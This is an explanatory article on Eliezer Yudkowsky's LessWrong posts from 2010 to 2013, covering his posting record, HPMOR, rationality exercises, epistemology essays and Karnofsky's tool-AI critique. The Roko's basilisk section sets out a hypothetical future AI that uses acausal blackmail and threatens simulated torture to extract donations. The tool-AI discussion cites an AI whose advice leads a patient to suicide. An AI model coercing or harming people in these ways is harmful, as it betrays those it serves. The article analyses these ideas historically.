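# Yudkowsky on LessWrong after the Sequences, 2010 to 2013

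## What Yudkowsky posted on LessWrong from 2010 to 2013

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and decision theory who founded LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, in February 2009. He seeded it with essays he had written almost daily between 2006 and 2009, at first for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The essays cover topics from probability theory and the psychology of error to the dangers of AI. They are called the Sequences because he arranged them in series to be read in order.

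Registered users could vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score, called karma, counted for both the piece and its writer. In these years the site had two sections, Main for finished essays and Discussion for everything else. Of the 1,183 respondents in the *2012 Survey Results*, the site's yearly census, 8.6% had posted in Main and 46% were lurkers, who read the site but wrote nothing.

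Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It studied what he called Friendly AI, meaning a superhumanly capable AI whose goals are good for people. In 2004 he proposed that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Under timeless decision theory (TDT), which he outlined on LessWrong in 2009, an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of every copy or accurate model of its own reasoning. For example, if two copies of one program must each decide whether to cheat the other, neither should cheat, because both will make the same decision.

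### The dated list

The best evidence for what Yudkowsky posted after the Sequences is a table that riceissa compiled on the code-sharing site GitHub, *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*. It lists the time, score and title of each post up to December 2018. A recount by quarter gives these totals.

| Year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
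| 2010 | 13 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 17 |
| 2011 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| 2012 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 29 |
| 2013 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 21 |

Yudkowsky published 79 posts in about 45 months, or roughly one every two and a half weeks. He had recently been writing one a day. The last of the 79 is from 16 September 2013, and he didn't post again until 2 July 2016.

The list is a third party's work, and its heading is a little misleading. "Non-sequence" must mean outside the original Sequences, because the list includes all the connected essays on truth and causation that Yudkowsky wrote in late 2012. Posts that he deleted before riceissa collected the data could be missing, and a meetup notice counts as much as a long essay. The list also leaves out comments, which is probably the largest gap, since much of the argument on a forum of this kind takes place there. There seems to be no published tally of his comments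 for these years, so the table measures how many posts he published, not how much he wrote.

The dates look sound. GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to the site's archive, gives the same posting time, to the minute, as riceissa does for Yudkowsky's job advertisement of 19 January 2012. The scores differ, 76 points against 54, so the karma figures are best read as a rough ranking.

With that said, the pattern is very uneven. Thirteen of the 17 posts of 2010 came by 14 March, and most of those were essays, several of them about how people argue. "Logical Rudeness" is about opponents who drop a refuted point and move to the next one without admitting anything. "Undiscriminating Skepticism", the last of the run, is about sceptics who scoff at every strange-sounding claim alike, and who therefore show no skill in telling the false ones from the true. Then the essays stop. For the rest of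 the year riceissa has two notices of events in July, an advertisement for a job in September and, in October, a request for "interesting invertible facts". (July was also the month in which Yudkowsky deleted a post by a user called Roko, which no count of his own posts would reveal.)

Yudkowsky posted least in 2011, and half of his posts that year were housekeeping or requests. He posted a rule about announcing meetups, appealed for money to fund a colleague at SIAI, and asked for an illustrator and for someone who could translate into Latin. His three highest-scoring posts of the period are also from 2011: "Working hurts less than procrastinating, we fear the twinge of starting" (149 points), "The 5-Second Level" (119) and "Epistle to the New York Less Wrongians" (103).

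Yudkowsky published nine posts in the first nine months of 2012. He published 20 in the last three months, most of them in the new series on truth and causation. In 2013 he posted fairly often until the end of June, including several posts on the mathematics of AI, and then less often.

### The novel

On 28 February 2010, two weeks before "Undiscriminating Skepticism", Yudkowsky published the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) on FanFiction.Net. In J. K. Rowling's books, an aunt and uncle who despise magic raise Harry, but in Yudkowsky's version the aunt has married an Oxford professor, who has taught the boy science at home. Harry arrives at the school of magic determined to experiment on magic. The story covers one school year in 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words, and ended on 14 March 2015. *ot16 avada threadavra* (2015), an open thread on the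 blog Slate Star Codex, advertised parties in cities around the world for the final weekend and warned newcomers that most people either loved the book or hated it.

The novel may have displaced the essays in the spring of 2010, but Yudkowsky also had another project. In an interview from about that time, he described a book on rationality, separate from the novel, for which he then planned 27 chapters. He also wrote essays in late 2012, when the novel was still more than two years from its end. He may have alternated between the novel and the essays. Comparing the dates of the novel's chapters with riceissa's list would test this.

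The list of his posts helps in assessing two accounts of his departure. The encyclopedia entry on LessWrong at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, says he made fan fiction his main occupation around 2013. But he had started the novel three years earlier, and 2013 was his second most productive year of the four, so the date is closer to when he stopped posting. LessWrong's own wiki says instead that MIRI's support had grown enough for him to leave community-building and work on AI research. His 2013 titles fit the wiki's explanation somewhat better. "Reflection in Probabilistic Logic", "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI" and "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" are about research, while only "How to Write Deep Characters" is plainly about fiction. But titles are weak evidence of how he spent his time, and both accounts may be true.

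Yudkowsky wrote the book to spread the skills he taught on LessWrong, and its chapters pointed readers to posts there. He told an interviewer in 2015 that the plot had simply come to him when he was reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction. He said that if he had to find a reason for the setting after the fact, it was that Rowling's world gives a curious thinker plenty to explore and that a great many potential readers already know it well.

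In the site's 2013 survey, which 1,636 people answered, a quarter said they had found LessWrong through Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR). In the *2012 Survey Results*, 23.5% had followed a link from another blog, 22.4% had been there since Overcoming Bias and 12.4% had come through a friend. HPMOR was therefore about as common a route to the site as any other. These shares cover only people who stayed and chose to fill in a survey, so they don't show how many of the novel's readers looked at the forum and left.

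Newcomers had not necessarily read the Sequences, as older users had. About a quarter of respondents to the 2012 survey had read nearly all of them, and 8.4% had not known they existed. The survey's compiler recommended the Sequences to that last group as the work of "the same guy who wrote Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality", apparently expecting them to know Yudkowsky first as a novelist.

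Readers also discussed the novel on LessWrong, and by April 2012, when it had reached chapter 84, they were on their fifteenth numbered discussion thread. Yudkowsky occasionally brought his two audiences together in his own posts, as with the request for a Latin translator. The novel also brought in some donations. MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across the institute, and four named HPMOR, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*.

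### From essays to exercises

Yudkowsky also tried in these years to turn the advice in his essays into something people could practise. In *The 5-Second Level*, posted on 7 May 2011, he argued that a rationality skill consists mostly of mental events that take five seconds or less, and that a teacher who cannot describe those events cannot train anyone to have them.

His main example is the advice "be specific". In an illustration from S. I. Hayakawa, who wrote on language, someone asked what red is may answer that it is a colour, and when asked what a colour is, may say it is a quality that things have. Each answer is vaguer than the one before. A better reply would be to point at a stop sign or a fire engine. Everyone agrees that it is better to be specific, but telling people to do it doesn't help, because the advice doesn't explain how.

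Yudkowsky therefore broke the moment into steps. Someone begins to say "red is a color" and stops. To do this, they must already have a sense of which statements are more abstract than others. They notice that the sentence is too abstract, feel the lack of an example, and dislike it enough not to take the easy way out and finish the sentence. That dislike triggers a procedure they have already learned: search memory for a case that fits, invent one, or ask why they were making the abstract statement. They may, for example, have been explaining red to a driver who had just run a traffic light. A good exercise takes people through these steps, which a lecture on abstraction does not do.

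Yudkowsky wrote in the post that someone teaching people to resist righteous indignation should not go into the evolutionary psychology of politics or the game theory of punishment, "which is unfortunately how I tended to write" in the Sequences. He also said he had no tested exercise for that skill.

An organisation formed around the project. Rice records a rationality "minicamp" in the summer of 2011 and the filing of papers for a nonprofit that July. On 19 January 2012 Yudkowsky posted an advertisement for people to design and write a curriculum, and nine days later he asked readers to help name the new organisation. In the advertisement, he compared the current situation to learning baseball from essays about baseball. The advertisement offered $3,000 a month to people who could invent exercises, write stories to go with them and test the result on live audiences. The only complete unit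 was on the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of continuing something because of what one has already spent on it.

The post has 179 comments on GreaterWrong. One reader asked how the designers would know that their exercises worked without a way to measure rationality, which seems to me the central difficulty. Participants had started to notice sunk costs in their own lives, but martial arts teachers and psychotherapy gurus could report similar results. The organisers answered that they were slowly working on measures, and that making exercises in the meantime did not make the lack of measures any worse.

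Yudkowsky then put the problem to the whole forum in a series called SotW ("skill of the week"), which had three posts in two months. Each post described a skill and offered $50 for any exercise that the organisers decided to test and $500 for any they adopted. The first, *SotW: Check Consequentialism*, posted on 29 March 2012, covered the habit of asking what good future events an action will cause. In it, he admitted that audiences had been unenthusiastic about his earlier method, a printed booklet of short scenarios for people to mark up alone.

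Yudkowsky had just seen something better in a class that Andrew Critch taught at Berkeley on Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. A helper touched an object to the back of Critch's neck, and Critch put the odds at 60 to 40 that it was a cellphone and not a pen. He then learned that it was red, green or blue, and raised the odds to 75 to 25. He gave no exact figure for the strength of this evidence, but his odds doubled from 3:2 to 3:1, which implies that he considered such a colour twice as likely on a phone as on a pen. The students then did the same in pairs. Yudkowsky was embarrassed that nobody on his side had thought of this.

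*SotW: Be Specific*, posted on 3 April, opens with the investor Paul Graham on stage, trying to get startup founders to say what their software did. One pair said that theirs provided better connections for people, a description that would also fit Facebook or the telegraph. The post also proposes a test, borrowed from logic, for when a statement is specific enough. To show that 7 times any positive whole number below 5 is less than 50, one can reason from general rules or work out 7, 14, 21 and 28. Yudkowsky guessed that a description is concrete enough when the listener can check it in the second way. Graham, for example, wanted a picture of a customer using the product, so that he could judge for himself whether it was better than its rival.

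No exercise had yet managed to teach this skill. Anna Salamon, who worked on the curriculum with Yudkowsky, had run a unit at the camps in which she named a category and people gave examples, but it did not seem to work. Attendees did learn the skill from instructors who kept asking them to be more specific, so it passed, in Yudkowsky's phrase, from master to apprentice.

In *SotW: Avoid Motivated Cognition*, on 28 May, Yudkowsky announced a $550 prize for the Monday–Tuesday game, which the organisers had tested and adopted. A player takes a belief and describes, starting from waking up, a Monday on which it is true and a Tuesday on which it is false. If the two days are the same, the belief was not about anything the player could observe. Other suggestions led to the Vague Consultant game, in which somebody offers to improve your business and you have to press them to explain how. The idea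 that the organisers had rated highest, in which people "channel" Paul Graham, failed with its test audience.

That last result reflects well on the method, since the organisers dropped their favourite after it did badly in the trial. But the trial relied on audience feedback, so a game could pass by being enjoyable and seeming apt. None of the three posts reports a test of whether people reasoned better a month later, which is where the objection from January had started.

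The new organization had gone by "Rationality Group", "Rationality Org" and, in the April skill post, the Center for Modern Rationality. According to Rice's timeline, the institute's progress report introduced it as the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) on 8 May 2012. CFAR did most of its later work on teaching offline, and Yudkowsky posted no more prize exercises.

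## The deletion of Roko's post in July 2010 and the ban that followed

On 23 July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko published "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Roko suggested that a benevolent future AI might punish people who had known about the dangers of AI and had given too little money to reduce them. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the subject from the forum for about five years.

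Users at first called Roko's post the Forbidden Post. A user called cousin_it introduced the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011. The name alludes to David Langford's story "BLIT" (1988), in which an image destroys the mind of anyone who looks at it. A basilisk in this sense is an extreme information hazard, meaning information that can harm the people who learn it or harm others as it spreads.

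### Roko's argument

The argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version on LessWrong's wiki, each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. A player who takes the other's choice as fixed will always defect, since $15 is more than $10 and $1 is more than nothing. An agent who follows causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, chooses acts by what they cause, and so defects even against an exact copy of itself. Two copies who follow Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) cooperate, because they will choose alike and $10 each is better than $1 each.

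Now suppose the players live at different times. Alice comes first and has read the program of Bob, who comes later. She is certain Bob will exist. His program makes him do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. If Bob reasons causally, the threat is empty, because by the time he exists Alice has either paid or not, and he would gain nothing by punishing her. Alice can see this in his code. If Bob follows TDT, however, he treats Alice's accurate model of him as a second copy of his own reasoning. Whatever he decides about punishment is also what she predicts, and her prediction determines whether she pays. Bob therefore seems to have a reason to carry out the threat, even though the two never communicate.

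This is acausal blackmail. Stuart Armstrong had already introduced the concept in a post that March, according to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a volunteer-written wiki that is generally hostile to LessWrong.

Roko put a future AI in Bob's place and the forum's readers in Alice's. The AI was benevolent and built on Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). About 150,000 people die every day, and such an AI might save many of them, so it would want people to have built it as early as possible. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) and didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. If those people were long dead, it could punish simulations of them. People who had never heard of the problem would be safe, since a threat cannot influence someone who doesn't foresee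 it. Those who had thought about this argument would be in the most danger, including anyone who gave more out of fear. Roko called the punishment unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian".

Roko also proposed a way out. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky favoured, every possible result of a gamble happens in some branch of reality. Someone who firmly resolved to give any winnings to AI research and then bought a lottery ticket would win in some branch and donate the money there. That might satisfy the AI for the price of a ticket. When a commenter asked Roko whether he was doing this, he answered "sure".

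Roko meant the post as an objection to building an AI on CEV, though many later accounts describe it as a reason to give money. The clearest evidence is an exchange from the original thread, quoted in Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015). A commenter had said that threats of torture were more likely to bring an angry mob to the gates of SIAI than more donations. Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks", and that the design should change to something that could not use threats against people working to reduce existential risk. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI (formerly SIAI), concluded that Roko wanted the opposite of donations. This is somewhat overstated, because the lottery scheme was a way for donors to meet the AI's demand. Still, Bensinger knew of no example of anyone using the argument to raise funds.

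### Why the threat fails

Most commenters rejected Roko's argument at the time, usually because the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. Once it exists, people have already donated or not, and torturing them would use up resources without changing that. This objection is decisive if the AI reasons causally, but Yudkowsky pointed out in 2014 that it is weaker otherwise. A decision theory that lets two players cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma gives each a reason to keep a promise even when doing so no longer benefits them, and it seems to give the same reason to carry out a threat.

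A bigger problem with the argument is that nobody can read the program of an AI that doesn't exist, whereas Alice had read Bob's. The AI would do best if people believed the threat and complied, and it then skipped the punishment, just as a player in the prisoner's dilemma does best by winning the other's trust and then defecting. Only someone with very exact knowledge of the AI could rule out a bluff, and unless the victim can rule it out, the AI has no reason to follow through. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to expose themselves to this kind of blackmail even on purpose, and he saw no reason why anyone would try.

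A sound agent would also refuse to pay. If Alice's settled policy is to ignore threats, and Bob knows it, then he can only lose by threatening her. She can still accept trades that benefit both of them. Yudkowsky later described a policy of this kind for a different problem, in which another player demands $6 when Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, and both get nothing if Yudkowsky refuses. He would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then get slightly less than 5/6 × $6, or $5, on average, and would have done better to ask for the fair share.

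According to LessWrong's wiki, nobody has formally shown that TDT or its successors resist blackmail in general, so the case for refusing is a reasonable expectation about an unfinished theory. But Roko's argument fails even without that expectation, because people know far too little about any future AI to be in Alice's position. RationalWiki also quotes a simpler reply from Yudkowsky, who said he would have built a different AI if he had expected a design to torture people.

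### Yudkowsky's two accounts

Roko had mentioned in the post that one person at SIAI was worried enough by the idea to have terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky quoted this in his reply, then wrote: "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." In capital letters, he told readers not to think in detail about superintelligences that might be considering whether to blackmail them, because only this could give such an AI a motive to follow through. He said he was banning the post because it gave people nightmares and might give distant superintelligences a motive to act against people "dumb enough to think about them in sufficient detail". He doubted that anyone that foolish knew enough detail, and wasn't sure that he did himself. He added that coming up with "a genuinely dangerous thought" took real cleverness, and that he was disheartened that people who could do so were not clever enough to keep quiet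 about it.

Yudkowsky then deleted the post and its comments and left a notice in their place. He wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would be enough to close the discussion even if all the issues in it "failed to be true, which is hopefully the case".

Yudkowsky gave a longer explanation on Reddit in 2014. He wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko because he was shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured had promptly put it on the public internet. He said it had never occurred to him that Roko's version might be right. He had immediately dropped the part about CEV and considered the whole class of similar ideas, any of which might work after some repair. He thought none of them could benefit a reader, so he saw no reason to leave the post up.

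The 2010 comment supports Yudkowsky on an important point, since nothing in it suggests that he expected an AI built on CEV to torture donors. He proposed leaving any worthwhile acausal trade to a Friendly AI, which he said would probably also act to cancel out blackmail by others. The blackmailers he had in mind were therefore other superintelligences, not the AI that SIAI hoped to build. He also called ignoring all such blackmail the "obvious equilibrium".

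Yudkowsky's earlier texts show less of the confidence he expressed in 2014. He had used the word "hopefully", which is odd if the idea was obviously wrong. He had also written that Roko "just did something" that might increase the motive of superintelligences to do extremely evil things, which a reader would naturally take to refer to Roko's post rather than some unknown variant. In 2014 he wrote that nobody had "actually been bitten" by the basilisk. This is hard to reconcile with the psychological damage mentioned in his notice, unless he meant that no AI had a real motive to hurt anyone.

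His critics read the deletion in different ways. A few months later, an anonymous RationalWiki editor took it to mean that Yudkowsky and other leading users thought that simply knowing the idea made it more likely to come true. David Auerbach gave a more careful reading in Slate in July 2014. He thought that Yudkowsky did not expect the basilisk to exist, and had banned the subject because the idea was dangerous to people who had committed themselves to TDT. This is fairly close to what Yudkowsky wrote in 2010, though Yudkowsky feared for anyone who thought about such an AI in enough detail. He probably thought Roko's scenario was wrong, suspected that something near it might be right, and was less sure how much the two differed than he remembered in 2014, when years of mockery had given him a reason to sound certain.

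Whatever Yudkowsky believed, he handled Roko's post badly by his own standard. In 2014 he said that experts should never discuss an information hazard, even to explain why it fails, but his 2010 comment had described the mechanism in capitals to everyone in the thread. Bensinger thought that Yudkowsky should not have used the post for a public scolding if someone might repair the argument, and that if nobody could, keeping up the ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real hazards. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky later called removing the post "a huge mistake".

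### The protests

Users argued about the deletion in that month's open thread. One was willing to take Yudkowsky's word that the post was dangerous, because Yudkowsky knew far more about AI. Another, who had read the post, saw two dangers. One was unlikely but extremely bad. The other was milder, but the post itself contained evidence that it had already happened (presumably the nightmares). A third user begged people to stop reading the discussion, and added a line in a simple cipher telling anyone still reading to stop.

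One user who opposed the deletions complained that "it might make an AI go wrong" could excuse anything from deleting a comment to killing people, and claimed to have a backup of the whole site, including everything Yudkowsky had deleted. Another argued that nobody could tell whether a given post raised or lowered the risk from AI, but that deleting posts clearly made the community look like "paranoid nutjobs".

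Roko deleted everything he had written on the site and left. He came back briefly some months later and wrote that he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas". He put the probability of the harm he feared at about 1 in 500.

In December 2010, a user called waitingforgodel published a protest post titled *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*. Seven weeks earlier, waitingforgodel had vowed to raise existential risk by 0.0001% each time Yudkowsky censored a post or comment. When Yudkowsky then deleted something, waitingforgodel carried out the threat within 20 minutes, by emailing or telephoning conservatives in support of a law that waitingforgodel thought would make an unfriendly AI more likely to arrive before a friendly one.

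A reader multiplied 0.0001% by the world's population and got an average of about 6,790 deaths for one deleted blog post. Another asked why the calculation left out people who might have lived later. A user who also resented the censorship, and had been voting for waitingforgodel's comments, called the response "insanely disproportional". Yudkowsky did not give in. He held that the only correct course was to ignore the extra risk, and he thought people should treat acausal blackmailers the same way.

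One of the more measured critics, who had experience running a large volunteer site, argued that the deletion had broken an expectation, which upsets people more than breaking a rule. Users had not thought of LessWrong as a place where posts disappear. A lawyer replied that censorship is serious when a government does it but much less so when a website's owner does, since people can easily write somewhere else.

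### How the ban spread the story

Many did write about it elsewhere. The RationalWiki entry grew into an article of its own, and because LessWrong users could not discuss the subject on their own site, it was the main source on the affair for several years. On 15 June 2014 the community weblog MetaFilter carried *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), which repeated whole sentences from the article, including one about people who had suffered "serious psychological distress". Auerbach's Slate article, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", followed a month later, and the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk that November. In *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022), a LessWrong user blamed Google, saying that anyone who looked up the forum, including every journalist, found RationalWiki near the top of the results.

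Some details changed as people repeated them. Roko had written that one person had nightmares. The Observer later reported a rumour that a reader had suffered a nervous breakdown, and Wikipedia for a time said that Yudkowsky had reported breakdowns in several readers. A former Wikipedia administrator traced these changes and called them a game of telephone, although the reference to several readers came partly from Yudkowsky, whose own notice had mentioned damage to "at least some readers". RationalWiki's article included a screenshot of dozens of deleted comments, but a LessWrong user who checked said it was from 2012. It probably shows later arguments about the ban rather than the original thread.

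By late 2014 moderators were no longer enforcing the ban strictly. *xkcd on the AI box experiment* (2014), a LessWrong thread about the webcomic, drew 234 comments, many of them on the basilisk and several critical of Yudkowsky. One user said Yudkowsky could hardly complain about people learning the story from RationalWiki when he had censored it on his own site for years. Another thought his angry replies made matters worse, and drafted a cheerful apology for him to use instead. A popular suggestion was to sell plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI. When some users asked why they had lost access to a LessWrong group on Facebook, Yudkowsky answered that he had removed everyone he saw making stupid comments, including people who had come to mock the basilisk.

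Bensinger announced in 2015 that the ban had ended, though moderators might still delete poor discussions. He pointed readers to a new article on the forum's wiki, which he seems to have written, since a commenter thanked him for it. So an employee of the institute that Yudkowsky founded probably wrote both of the fullest defences of LessWrong in this affair. They do quote Yudkowsky's angry comment at length, and Bensinger put much of the blame for the myth on the site's moderation.

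### How many people believed it

Auerbach wrote that at least some LessWrong members accepted all the assumptions that make the basilisk dangerous. He didn't say how many, and Bensinger objected that the number was what mattered. Gwern, a prominent user, thought only a few took it very seriously, but the ban had made the number hard to check.

The comments on *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* give some idea of opinion in 2010. At least two people said the basilisk was the only thing they wished they didn't know. Several found it silly, and one who had never read it was glad of the ban. Another user had not taken Roko's post seriously at first, and became severely distressed only after learning that Yudkowsky had censored it, because this showed that others took the idea seriously. The user largely blamed existing anxiety, depression and isolation, but in this one case the ban contributed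 to the harm Yudkowsky wanted to prevent.

The only real figures come from the community's 2016 survey. Of the 1,469 people who answered a question on whether Roko's argument was correct, 75 (5.1%) said yes, 23.1% said yes but that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 71.8% said no. Eight of the 75 had also said they didn't know what the argument was, and a few percent of people will agree to almost anything in a survey. About a fifth of respondents had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, even if only for a moment. Of 1,518 respondents, 93 had worried about it for a day or longer, including six who had worried for nine months or more.

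These answers came six years after the deletion, and people whom the idea had badly upset may have left by then. Even so, the answers fit Gwern's impression much better than the picture of a frightened community. Firm believers were rare, but a small number of people did suffer from the idea.

The New York Times reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, who is associated with a small group called the Zizians, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. It quoted a blog post in which LaSota described coming to believe that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would inflict endless torture as a punishment for trying to save the world. This was a variant of Roko's scenario, in which a friendly AI punishes people for not trying hard enough.

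## The essays of 2012 and 2013 on truth, AI design and tiny probabilities

Yudkowsky returned to long essays in October 2012 with *Highly Advanced Epistemology 101 for Beginners*, a series of 16 posts that he finished the following January. He announced it as groundwork for a second series, on open problems in Friendly AI. He probably started with such basic questions because anyone who wants an AI to have accurate beliefs and good goals must first say what "accurate" and "good" mean.

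### Truth, causes and numbers

The first post opens with a test for young children. Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children under four usually say that Sally will look in the box. Older children say the basket, because they can track where the marble is separately from where Sally thinks it is. Yudkowsky held that a belief is true when the world is the way the belief represents it, which philosophers call the correspondence theory. He answered the objection that we can only compare one belief with another by saying that his beliefs determine what he expects from an experiment, but only reality determines the result, so someone who firmly believes he can fly will still fall if he steps off a cliff.

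On this view, a meaningful statement needs some possible state of the world that would make it true, but it doesn't have to be testable. A photon that has travelled far enough into an expanding universe can never affect us again, yet it makes sense to say that it still exists. By contrast, students might learn to call certain authors "post-utopian" (a term Yudkowsky made up) and pass an exam on it, even if the word describes nothing about those authors' books.

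One reader objected that prediction is only one use of a belief. A rule such as "if A happens, do X" can guide someone well without predicting anything, and people also use beliefs to impress or mislead their neighbours. The objection is right about how people use beliefs, but whether a rule works is a question about the world, so an answer to it is true only if it corresponds to reality.

In *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models*, Yudkowsky explained how survey data can sometimes show which way causation runs, using a method that Judea Pearl and others developed in the 1980s. He made up a survey of about 423,000 people, recording whether each was overweight, exercised, and had recently visited the website Reddit. In his data 10% of exercisers are overweight, against 28% of everyone else, so exercise seems to keep weight down. But adding exercisers and non-exercisers together gives this:

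| | Uses Reddit | Doesn't | Share using Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overweight | 12,240 | 76,136 | 13.8% |
| Not overweight | 47,222 | 287,144 | 14.1% |

Weight and Reddit use are almost unrelated. They would be correlated if exercise reduced both, or if weight affected exercise and exercise affected Reddit use. In the remaining diagram, weight and Reddit use each affect exercise, and exercise affects neither. The full data fit this diagram. Among people who exercise, 6.5% of those who are overweight use Reddit, compared with 12.1% of the rest, because someone who exercises despite one deterrent is less likely to have the other.

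Readers objected that weight and exercise affect each other over time. A better diagram would have last month's weight influencing this month's exercise, and last month's exercise influencing this month's weight, but data from a single point in time cannot show that. The method also assumes that separate influences don't happen to cancel out. It is still a good example of how a correlation can carry more information than people expect.

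In his posts on logic, Yudkowsky discussed what makes a statement about numbers true, given that no physical object is the number four. His answer was that axioms pick out one structure from all the possible ones, and that the statement is about this structure. Suppose the axioms are that zero is a number, every number has a successor, no two numbers share a successor, and zero is not the successor of anything. The ordinary numbers fit these axioms, but so do the ordinary numbers plus an extra endless line of elements that can't be reached by counting. To exclude the extra elements, one adds the axiom that, for any property, if zero has it and the successor of every number that has it also has it, then every number has it.

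Only second-order logic can fully express the phrase "any property", and no mechanical procedure can produce all of its valid conclusions. First-order logic has such a procedure but cannot exclude the extra numbers. Logicians disagree about which limitation is worse, and Yudkowsky wrote a separate post about the controversy.

In *Mixed Reference*, posted on 5 December 2012, Yudkowsky argued that some statements are true because of physical facts and logic together. If one pile has two apples and another has three, the numbers of apples multiply to six. This depends on a physical fact, the number of apples in each pile, and a logical operation, multiplication. There are only five apples and no physical six on the table, yet the statement isn't pure mathematics either, because someone could make it false by eating an apple. Yudkowsky proposed that everything meaningful can eventually be expressed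 as such a combination, and called this the Great Reductionist Thesis. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, nobody else would have" describes a history that never happened, but it can still be true if nobody shoots Kennedy in an accurate causal model of the real world with Oswald's action changed. He planned to treat fairness and goodness similarly.

The first reply was "Why two?" Yudkowsky answered that he had got down to two crisp things, and that nobody had proposed a third that was equally crisp. He admitted that his picture still included "magical reality fluid", his deliberately silly name for whatever makes some experiences more likely than others. Another reader asked whether the thesis was itself a statement of physics and logic, since otherwise it would be meaningless by its own standard. Yudkowsky gave the project about a 50% chance of working as described, and said it would have failed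 if the fluid turned out to be necessary, so it is better regarded as a research programme than as a thesis.

The series on open problems came out only in pieces. Yudkowsky numbered a June 2013 post as the second open problem in Friendly AI, and other problems appeared in separate essays. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, he said his next task was still to describe "a bunch of open problems", and that he might write the first draft on Facebook.

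### Karnofsky and tool AI

People had repeatedly asked Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, to assess SIAI. On 11 May 2012 he explained on LessWrong, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, why GiveWell would not recommend it. He thought that withholding money from SIAI would probably serve its mission better than donating.

Karnofsky also criticised the organisation for having few impressive endorsements and no clear measures of success. Its staff seemed to spend most of their time on things other than AI theory. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the organisation, 22% of that year's budget. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but he didn't think they showed that their author was unusually rational, any more than good essays about basketball show that the writer can play.

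Luke Muehlhauser, SIAI's new executive director, agreed with much of this. When he first phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it.

In the first of his three objections to SIAI's theory, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if SIAI built an AI it believed to be Friendly and 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof. The proof might be wrong or might establish the wrong thing, and nobody would have tested the design by experiment. The third was that SIAI's picture of the future was too specific, because other software might change the world so much first that any theory of Friendliness written in 2012 would be irrelevant.

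His second objection, which drew the most discussion, concerned a kind of software that Karnofsky called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores many routes and displays the best, and the user decides whether to drive it. An agent and a tool both calculate which action would best achieve some result, but the agent carries out the action, while the tool reports it with its likely consequences and the alternatives. He thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, and that a very capable AI could also work this way. In his view, such an AI would have no goals of its own and so no reason to deceive anyone, and it could help people design a safe agent later. He complained that SIAI had barely discussed the idea.

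Yudkowsky replied to the tool proposal on 12 June and left most of the other criticisms to colleagues. He first argued that SIAI's work would be useful whether people built tools or agents. A tool would also need an accurate model of the world and a way to identify its user within that model, so designing a safe one would take almost the same skills as designing a safe agent.

He then argued that tools are less simple than they sound. Google Maps doesn't check every route, and an AI solving harder problems could search only a tiny part of the possible plans, so its suggestions would depend on how it searched as well as on what the user wanted. It would also have to explain its suggestions, but a chess program's full reason for a move, for example, is a tree of billions of positions, which nobody can read. Rewarding explanations that people find accurate creates other problems. In an example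 from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky answered the charge of neglect by listing prominent AI researchers and science fiction writers who had thought about the problem without arriving at tool AI. He also argued that most software doesn't make suggestions. A car, for example, adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver. Finally, he argued that society needs specialists who can compare such designs, just as it needs specialists in charity evaluation.

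He also challenged Karnofsky's 90% estimate. He argued that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and asked how anyone could know in advance that a hundred careful experts would miss something. He thought an AI without a proof of safety was sure to fail, but he had never thought a proof would guarantee safety.

Karnofsky answered in the comments that programmers already build interfaces that make complicated software understandable, as with Google Maps. Yudkowsky replied that the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, was a blend of 107 algorithms, and that working out the reasons for its choices would be considerably harder. Karnofsky suspected that the people who built it had good interfaces for working out those reasons.

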